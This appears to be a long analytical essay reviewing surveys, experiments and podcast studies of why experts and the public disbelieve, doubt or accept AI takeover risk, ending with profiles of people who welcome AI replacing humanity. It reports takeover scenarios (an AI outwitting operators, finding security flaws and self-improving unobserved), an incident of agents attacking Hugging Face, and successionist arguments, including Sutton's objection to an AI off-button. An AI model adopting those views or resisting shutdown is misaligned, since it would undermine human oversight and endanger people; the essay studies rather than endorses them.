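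| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | Disbelief or doubt about timing |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Doubt about timing |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | Disbelief |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | Disbelief |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | Worry about takeover |
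| Some AIs, now or in future, may be moral patients | 57% | One condition for acceptance |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Worry about some catastrophe |

Doubt about timing was therefore about as common among these experts as any single reason for disbelief. Since 43 per cent thought people overstate the risks and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. This is reasonable, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Some respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. One wrote that the pressing risk was unethical corporations using AI rather than evil AI, and another was more worried about slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

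Field found that people who thought AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that we could turn them off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" perspective combines the belief that AI will develop drives for self-preservation with the belief that researchers should be concerned. How much people agreed that we could turn AI off was also related to how soon they wanted AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted it soon averaged 3.4, and people who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

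Field concludes that experts fall into two groups, but the evidence shows only that certain beliefs are correlated, which is also possible when views vary continuously. The average answer to the statement about tools was 3.06, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.07. The standard deviation would have been about 2 if respondents had split roughly equally between strongly agreeing and strongly disagreeing, so many must have answered near the middle.

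### Whether unfamiliarity explains disbelief

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Instrumental convergence is central to the case for concern, but 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Just 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

The people who knew less about safety research were less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

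The link is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The comparison about turning AI off also depends on very few people. Only 23 per cent of respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and the 15 per cent of that group who trusted the off switch were only three or four people.

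Even a strong link would not show that ignorance causes disbelief. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who think the subject is a waste of time will not learn its vocabulary. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms are probably the most likely to believe in astrology, but this does not show that astronomers are sceptical because they haven't read enough about it.

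Including safety researchers in the sample could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that a survey includes ten safety researchers, who all know the terms and take the risk seriously, and 90 other experts, of whom 20 know the terms. Half of these other experts, whether or not they know the terms, think that people overstate the risk. Ten of the 30 experts who know the terms (33 per cent) would then think that people overstate the risk, compared with 50 per cent of those who don't. Familiarity would appear to reduce disbelief by 17 points even though it had changed nobody's view.

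Most of Field's safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field ran the study. Their average scores probably come from only seven people, since all nine published averages match multiples of one seventh, after rounding.

Field found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with some standard ideas in machine learning. A sceptic could argue that this unfamiliarity explains their worry, just as unfamiliarity with safety research might explain disbelief. Neither correlation shows which side is right.

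Field's survey did include a small experiment that could, in principle, have tested cause and effect. A computer randomly assigned each participant one of four passages:

- an essay by Stuart Russell summarising the problem of giving AI the right goals;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
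- a *Wired* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison.

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing. One complained that a passage contained no evidence, and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

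The experiment gives little support to the idea that more information would remove disbelief, but it is also weak evidence against it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. If Field had compared only the final answers, two groups of that size would have needed to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing how much each person's answers changed is more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. The experiment also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is very different from learning a field.

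### Where the arguments part ways

Experts who disagree about the conclusion may still agree about most of the reasons. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points of disagreement in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long conversations with scientists, engineers and business leaders. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI between 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and five types of premise. The following invented argument contains one of each:

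- **Factual:** companies already give AI systems access to the internet.
- **Forecast:** AI will be able to outwit its operators within ten years.
- **Causal:** a system that can outwit its operators can escape from their control.
- **Definitional:** permanent loss of control counts as a takeover even if nobody dies.
- **Evaluative:** a takeover would be terrible.

Someone could reject this argument by denying any of its five premises. Speakers often leave premises unstated, especially evaluative ones, so the language models also filled in premises that the rest of an argument seemed to require. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

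On existential risk, the study found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and asked the models whether one person could hold both. The models classified 82 per cent of the pairs as incompatible. The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. For example, if two people disagree about whether engineers will have time to add safeguards only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, the speed of improvement is the root disagreement.

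| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were about cause and effect or about what will happen. Disagreements about facts were only half as common as the number of factual premises would suggest, and disagreements about values were also less common than expected. The guests mostly disagreed about whether AI would take over or cause a similar disaster, and seldom about whether that would be bad.

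The study pairs remarks made up to eight years apart, which is one reason for caution. A guest who said in 2018 that superintelligence was nowhere in sight might agree today with a guest who said in 2025 that it was close, but the study could count them as disagreeing about a forecast. Another reason is that people checked the extraction of arguments but not the later comparisons between them.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

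Two of the podcast's guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, hold nearly opposite views. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of existential catastrophe and describes LeCun's as effectively zero. In the study by Koçak and colleagues, LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that engineers can manage them step by step. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and he compares doing so to building a perpetual motion machine.

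The study finds seven disagreements between them and identifies three as roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is about a causal claim, that good AI systems could stop rogue ones and so make failures recoverable. The third is whether the historical pattern of people finding a defence against each new technology applies to a danger that allows no second chance. The study classes this third disagreement as factual, but it is a question about whether the past is a good guide to the future.

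According to the study, the other four disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed on how gradually AI will improve. This seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy also argues that no method can verify with complete certainty what a system that rewrites itself will do, and he could still think so even if progress were slow. The two language models that did the initial work often differed over such cases. Both matched the final decision about what was a root in only 72.5 per cent of the disagreements on existential risk.

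LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions are also more compatible than they look, because a risk can be manageable even if nobody can guarantee safety. Suppose both men put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 10,000 per year (an invented figure), or about 1 per cent over a century. LeCun might call that manageable, since he is content with reliability like that of jet engines. Yampolskiy might say the problem remained unsolved, since his standard is permanent safety. They would then disagree about how small a chance of extinction is tolerable, which is partly a disagreement about values. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men's values do not clash, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but people who agree on that can still tolerate different levels of risk.

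Another pair in the study disagrees about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that warnings of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable and contradictory, because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world but liable to be derailed by a bug. Eliezer Yudkowsky in effect replies with a specific story in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself unobserved. More facts about present AI might not settle this, because the two would first have to agree on whether such a story is a scientific claim.

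### Acceptance hidden among optimists and pessimists

The low share of disagreements about values suggests that few of the podcast's guests would accept a takeover, but the study's method could hide some who would. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments on each side by how they work, regardless of whether the speaker liked the outcome. The pessimistic side includes seven arguments, from six speakers, that AI will make humans obsolete and become a successor species. The published summary does not record whether those speakers dreaded or welcomed this.

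Some arguments on the optimistic side come close to acceptance. According to four of them, machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died out. According to three others, no future made up of people, machines or hybrids is inherently threatening. One speaker argued that extinction from AI would be less bad than extinction from disease, because AI would probably keep something interesting going on in the universe.

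The table below roughly sorts the whole optimistic side, using the study's counts. The study lists 101 arguments for 87 conclusions, so some conclusions count more than once.

| Nearest position | Examples | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | AI lacks evolved drives; people can keep control; the real danger is human misuse | 55 |
| Low priority | Climate change or engineered diseases matter more; fear of AI distracts from present harms | 13 |
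| AI's benefits outweigh the danger | AI will help to prevent other catastrophes | 13 |
| Doubt about timing | There is no credible path to superintelligence soon | 12 |
| Something close to acceptance | Machines could carry on the human legacy | 8 |

Disbelief is the main reason for optimism among these guests. Of the 115 pessimistic arguments, 11 describe AI replacing, outlasting or outcompeting humans. Even if all 11 came from people who welcomed the prospect, they and the eight in the table would make up only about 9 per cent of the arguments on both sides combined.

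The larger problem is that the study compares only optimists with pessimists. Two guests might both expect AI to replace humanity, one with horror and the other with delight. If the study labels both pessimistic, it never compares them, so their disagreement, which is entirely about values, does not appear in the results. The 11.1 per cent therefore measures how often values divide optimists from pessimists, but not how often they divide people who make the same prediction.

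### Opponents in the same room

For its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly what they disagree about. Small groups of experts with opposing views spent months in structured discussion. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two sides moved little closer together. Their disagreement came mainly from causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence and control, rather than from moral differences.

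This method has an important advantage over analysing podcasts, because participants can press each other to state values they would otherwise leave unsaid. Koçak and colleagues reasonably use the result to answer the objection that their own study misses hidden conflicts over values. If months of discussion barely brought experts together, the single short passage in Field's reading experiment was unlikely to have much effect.

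But the adversarial collaboration has the same limitation as the podcast study, because it also compares people who disagree about how great the risk is. The two studies' agreement is therefore good evidence that worried people and disbelievers are divided by forecasts and causal claims, but weaker evidence that acceptance is rare.

The way each method selects participants could also hide accepters. Fridman chooses his guests, and a guest who would be happy for machines to replace humanity may prefer not to say so to a large audience. Field's statements came from the objections that experts raised when Gates presented the case for concern. That case is mainly about whether AI would be dangerous, so experts were likely to object that it would not be. None of the nine statements was about whether replacement by AI could be acceptable.

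The statement about moral patients came nearest, with 57 per cent agreeing. Agreement had little connection with people's other answers, and the few safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics or people in industry. Thinking that AI could matter morally evidently does not make experts relaxed about losing control to it.

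## Experiments on how people judge extinction and on what changes their minds

Psychologists have asked the public whether human extinction would be bad, a question that rarely appears in opinion polls or surveys of AI researchers. Most people say it would be, though they often seem to think more about the deaths than about the lost future. Other researchers have tested whether talks, essays and headlines make people more worried about AI, and found that they usually do, but only slightly.

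### How bad people think extinction would be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. In three of them, participants said whether human extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
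|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, July 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| 143 Chinese people, February 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| 251 Americans, March 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The share who answered "neither good nor bad" is much larger than the polls about AI would suggest. In those polls, only about 6% of people seemed to be unconcerned for a reason other than disbelief. But some people who gave this answer may not be indifferent. Someone who agrees with Todd May that extinction would be a tragedy for humans and a relief for other animals might think the two roughly cancel out.

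People's answers are also not very firm. In the 2024 study, 66.1 per cent of participants called extinction bad, but when they were then asked to rate how bad it would be from 1 to 7, 73.7 per cent chose a number above the midpoint. At least 7.6 per cent therefore rated extinction as fairly bad just after declining to call it bad.

The 6 to 9 per cent who said "good" may not be successionists either. Some may have been thinking of animals and others of religion. A survey of 1,409 American adults, described in PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, covered whether the end of the world would be a good thing and whether a divine force would cause it. Someone could welcome the end of the world for religious reasons without wanting machines to replace humanity.

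Participants in the studies by Coleman and colleagues gave three main reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. Most pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a lot of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered a painless one bad. Most people therefore seem to disagree with the philosophers who see nothing wrong with a painless extinction.

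### Whether people count the lost future

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) studied about 2,500 people, most of whom took part in an experiment based on Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

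Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. People who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad". With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who counted only deaths would choose the first.

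Each participant received one of five versions at random:

- **Control:** the outcomes as described above.
- **Zebras:** the catastrophes kill 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras instead of its people.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophes kill nobody but leave 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder:** the control version, plus a request to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover if some people survived.
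- **Utopia:** if anyone survives, humanity eventually enjoys a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

The table shows what share of the people who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers a separate group of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. This group and the Oxford students saw only the control and utopia versions.

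| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

A few sentences about the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's views on the subject may be relatively unstable, partly because most of them have not thought much about it. The utopia version had an even larger effect, but the happy future may not explain the whole increase, because only this version's description of extinction includes the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture.

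Both British and American participants were nearly twice as likely to judge extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras rather than humans. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel less strongly for the individual zebras that die than for individual humans, so they think more about the species.

The sterilisation version resembles the infertility case that Scheffler discusses. It had a clear effect in Britain, but the smaller increase in America could be due to chance. Even in Britain, slightly more than half of the participants thought the first difference was greater. This is compatible with Scheffler's prediction that infertility would dismay us, because sterilising 80 per cent of people would also do enormous harm to those who wanted children.

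People can think that extinction is not uniquely bad without being indifferent to it. Everyone who answered the second question had already ranked extinction as the worst outcome. Many of them may share Finneron-Burns's view that people who are never born have no complaint. In a separate study of 183 Americans, the average participant felt strongly that humanity should prevent extinction but was close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

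The experiment is less informative about people who really are indifferent to extinction. About 17 per cent of the British control group and 34 per cent of the Oxford one ranked the three outcomes in some other order, so the researchers did not ask them the second question. Those left out could easily include people who do not mind extinction. Some may also have misread the task, or preferred extinction to a ruined world in which the survivors suffered.

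### An extinction that AI survives

There appears to be no published experiment in which people judge a future where humanity dies out and an AI civilisation continues. The utopia version shows that people care more about losing the future when they expect it to be happy, but it describes a future of happy humans. Nobody knows whether participants would see any value in a future of happy machines.

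Researchers could test whether people see AI successors as a replacement for humanity by adding two versions to Schubert and colleagues' experiment. Everyone dies in the third outcome of both versions, but in one nothing follows and in the other conscious AI systems go on to live long and happy lives. If far fewer people found extinction uniquely bad in the second version, this would suggest that many see AI successors as at least a partial replacement. A third version with unconscious machines would show whether consciousness matters to them.

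### How highly people rank preventing extinction

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is this century from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The median estimate was 5 per cent in both American surveys and 15 per cent in the Chinese one, although the difference between the countries could be due to chance. In the 2022 survey, 92.4 per cent of Americans thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but the same people might be more fatalistic about the risk from AI.

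Participants' views about priorities were inconsistent. In the 2022 survey, 62.7 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when participants said how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that priority, the median answer was 30 per cent, and 71.4 per cent gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. At least 34 per cent must therefore have said both that reducing the risk should be the highest priority and that extinction was not likely enough to justify this.

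Preventing extinction did worse when people had to compare it with other goals. The 2024 participants ranked eight social issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. People disagreed a lot about where it belonged. The ranks they gave it were more spread out than random ranks would be, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

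Two experiments tried to make people give preventing extinction a higher priority. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million before considering one that would kill everyone on Earth. For each risk, they said how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The comparison reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But it did not significantly change how people divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it.

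In the second experiment, about half of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. In one exercise, precautions against an unlikely volcanic eruption were worth paying for because it could kill thousands of people. The training had no effect on priorities, which averaged −0.69 among people who received it and −0.68 among those who did not. However, the trained group's median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the other group. Since priorities did not fall with the estimated probability, they may not rise much with it either.

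The two control groups differed by about 1.2 points, far more than the effect of either intervention. People in the first experiment slightly favoured preventing extinction, while people in the second slightly favoured the other issues, even though both groups were Americans surveyed on the same online platform within about two months of each other. Small differences in the questions may explain this. Whatever the cause, answers about the priority of extinction are hard to interpret without the exact wording.

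### Talks, essays and short arguments

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, raised common objections, and then the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report how 89 audience members answered the same survey before and after the event.

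The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People who choose to attend a talk with this title, and who start at around 50 per cent, are a poor guide to how anyone else would react. The study also had no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Random changes are an unlikely explanation, because they would probably have moved about as many people down as up, but some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. About 180 people attended, and those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey.

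The talk seemed to have more effect on newcomers. Sixty per cent of people who said they had heard a little about the subject before the talk raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the organisers asked about previous knowledge only after the event, so people who found the talk eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before.

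*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports an older test that did include a comparison group and a follow-up. In 2016, Scott Alexander asked more than 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, the placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four essays on AI had a significantly greater effect than the placebo, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another.

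A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained among the readers who came back. Half a point is about 6 per cent of the range from 1 to 10, similar to the change at Harvard. These readers were unusual too, since 60 per cent already knew the debate fairly well and many liked Alexander's writing. One commenter suspected that some had reported more concern out of politeness.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports weaker effects among ordinary Americans. In the largest of its four polls, 500 people gave their P(doom) before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. Twenty per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 per cent. AI Impacts describes the project as small and "scrappy", so the exact figures deserve little weight.

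One of the eleven arguments was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates. Evidently, people asked to judge arguments about danger may call one compelling even if it describes no danger, so an audience's praise is not a reliable sign that a speaker has changed anyone's mind.

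Counterarguments made a large difference. When AI Impacts listed some under each argument in an early round, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. This suggests that a small increase after people hear one side may disappear once they hear the other, though the audience at Harvard heard objections and still raised its estimates on average.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24 per cent, so the experts' figure may have reassured many of them.

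### Headlines, present harms and real examples

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none.

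Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

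People in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The distraction hypothesis therefore looks weak as a claim about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether discussion of extinction takes newspaper space or parliamentary time away from other problems, and they report no later follow-up.

A headline can also make people think AI is more dangerous without making them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives, so they recommend that campaigners talk about harms closer to everyday life.

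Focus groups from summer 2026 suggest that a concrete example can also make catastrophic risks from AI more believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

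This was not a randomised experiment, and the second script differed in other ways, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Still, it is the second piece of evidence that appeals to authority work badly. Engagious also found in the first round that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so someone can want safeguards without believing that AI will take over. The proposals included making companies report dangerous incidents and keep a way of switching AI off in a crisis.

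### Why a higher probability may not change a person's mind

The studies of talks, essays, arguments and headlines mostly measured how likely or dangerous people thought an AI disaster was. This is the right measure if the aim is to persuade disbelievers, but people who reject the case for concern on moral grounds would respond differently.

Under the formula for concern, if a talk persuades people to raise P(takeover if built) from 0.2 to 0.3, the worried person's concern rises from 18 to 27. The concern of the accepter and the indifferent person stays at zero. The successionist, who values the successor at 150, looks forward to the takeover even more, with concern falling from −9 to −13.5. All four would show the same increase on the main question in the Harvard survey.

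That question also had no deadline, so the answers could not show whether anyone had stopped thinking of the danger as distant. Alexander asked about some of the steps separately. After the essays, the average rating rose from 5.7 to 5.9 for the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100, from 6.4 to 6.8 for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, and from 6.8 to 7.1 for a hostile one defeating humanity. The essays seem to have reduced disbelief slightly more than doubt about timing. None of these questions was about whether defeat would be bad.

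The Harvard survey came a little closer to measuring indifference with a question about whether preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a net change of two people, and nobody recorded why they had not agreed before. Schubert and colleagues used a long-term reminder that changed judgements of value, but only among people who had already ranked extinction as the worst outcome.

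Alexander's data may include a few people whom arguments about probability could not persuade. A commenter found four readers who gave the maximum score of 10 to human-level AI arriving, turning hostile and defeating humanity, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. Another commenter suggested that they might expect clever people to prevent the disaster, since one of the questions assumed that nobody made any particular effort to do so. They could also have been fatalists, or people who would not mind losing to a machine, but they were not asked for their reasons.

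## People who say they would welcome being replaced by AI

There are few polls or experiments on whether people would accept an AI successor, so the best evidence about successionists comes from what a few people have said in talks, interviews and private conversations. Some of them spoke on the record, while others were quoted anonymously or are known only through someone else's account.

Predicting that AI will replace us is different from recommending it, since a person could be horrified by what they predict. Someone who thinks it would be acceptable for a good enough AI to replace us could still fight hard against the wrong sort of AI.

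| Person | Claim | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page, co-founder of Google | Digital life should come next | A witness's account of an argument at a party |
| Richard Sutton, computer scientist | Succession will happen, could be good and should be voluntary | His own words in a published interview |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of effective accelerationism | Intelligence will spread, and we should speed this up whatever it is made of | His own writing |
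| Daniel Faggella, AI market researcher | AI should replace us if it is worthy | His own speeches |
| A researcher at a major AI company | It is acceptable if no humans survive | An anonymous remark to a reporter |

### Page's quarrel with Musk

The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* that Larry Page and Elon Musk argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes Page as saying that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Landymore took this from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who took it from Tegmark. Sigal Samuel adds, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), that Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. Musk has also told the story, but he took part in the argument and now runs a rival AI company.

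The story is decent evidence that Page welcomed digital successors, because the word "desirable" expresses approval as well as a forecast. It is poor evidence that he wanted humans to disappear. He could have wanted digital minds to flourish and still expected humans to live alongside them, and he may have been thinking only of minds that would carry on what people value.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

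Sutton, who won the Turing Award, set out his view in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the whole world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

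He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. The first step of his argument is weaker than it looks, because rival states have sometimes agreed on a single limit, such as a ban on certain nuclear tests, while agreeing on little else. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fourth step, arguing that people can keep power away from capable machines. And since the conclusion includes augmented humans, it could come true with people still in charge.

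Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to influence what the successors would be like, so accepting the forecast does not by itself mean welcoming succession. Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming it. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. He expects AI to be different because people will understand its design and so be able to change it. He regards this change from replication to design as one of the four great stages of the universe, and thinks we should be proud of bringing it about.

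Today's AI does not fit this description very well, because developers train it without fully understanding the result. Sutton may mean a future kind of AI, but then his pride is premature, because nobody has built it yet.

Sutton also compares AI systems to children, and asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would not, but they do restrain toddlers, and societies have police to restrain adults. Patel said we would not happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our descendants. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on, but he accepted that we might teach general principles. He added that any change should be voluntary.

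Some of Sutton's other remarks conflict with his insistence on consent, since nobody volunteers to be wiped out. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also told Price that it would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an article by a critic, quotes him as saying that AI may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

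Sutton's public talks are mostly about cooperation. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and argues against centralised control based on fear. In a keynote in Edmonton he recommended facing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his worry that calls for control could divide actors who can coexist peacefully. Sutton clearly predicts succession and wants people to feel good about it. It is much less clear whether he would accept a violent succession, and the quotations that suggest this are from short extracts that other people chose.

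### Effective accelerationism

Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Samuel reports that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning the intelligence he wants to spread need not be made of living cells.

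Verdon bases this on physics. In a passage that the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He thinks the universe strongly favours futures where more of this happens, and that we should help bring them about. Even if he is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that these futures are good, just as turning a lot of stored energy into disorder doesn't make a forest fire good.

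Having no allegiance to biology is also a weaker position than wanting biology to end. Verdon's statements imply that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and they seem to imply that it would be preferable if machines turned out to be better at capturing energy. But he does not call for anyone to remove humans in these statements.

His admirers may not go that far. Samuel says that powerful people in technology support e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". But Altman was boasting about speed, and Andreessen expects AI to give people a golden age of abundance, according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. In a manifesto that Kulveit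 quotes as raw material for successionism, Andreessen writes that we "will always be the masters of technology", which implies that he does not expect AI to replace us.

### The worthy successor

Faggella organises invitation-only symposia about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. Samuel attended one at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. In his speech there, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further than we can, and have better experiences than any we can imagine, we should consider letting it. He said that people who want to preserve the species as it is would tie all our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes".

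His recommendation is conditional, because an AI that felt nothing would have no flame to carry. His discussion with Wright in *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026) covers two traits of a worthy successor and the kinds of succession to avoid.

Faggella's comparison with a torch gives us a reason to create conscious AI, if we can, but no reason to let humanity end, because one torch can light another and go on burning. To justify letting humanity end, he would also have to claim that humans would get in the way.

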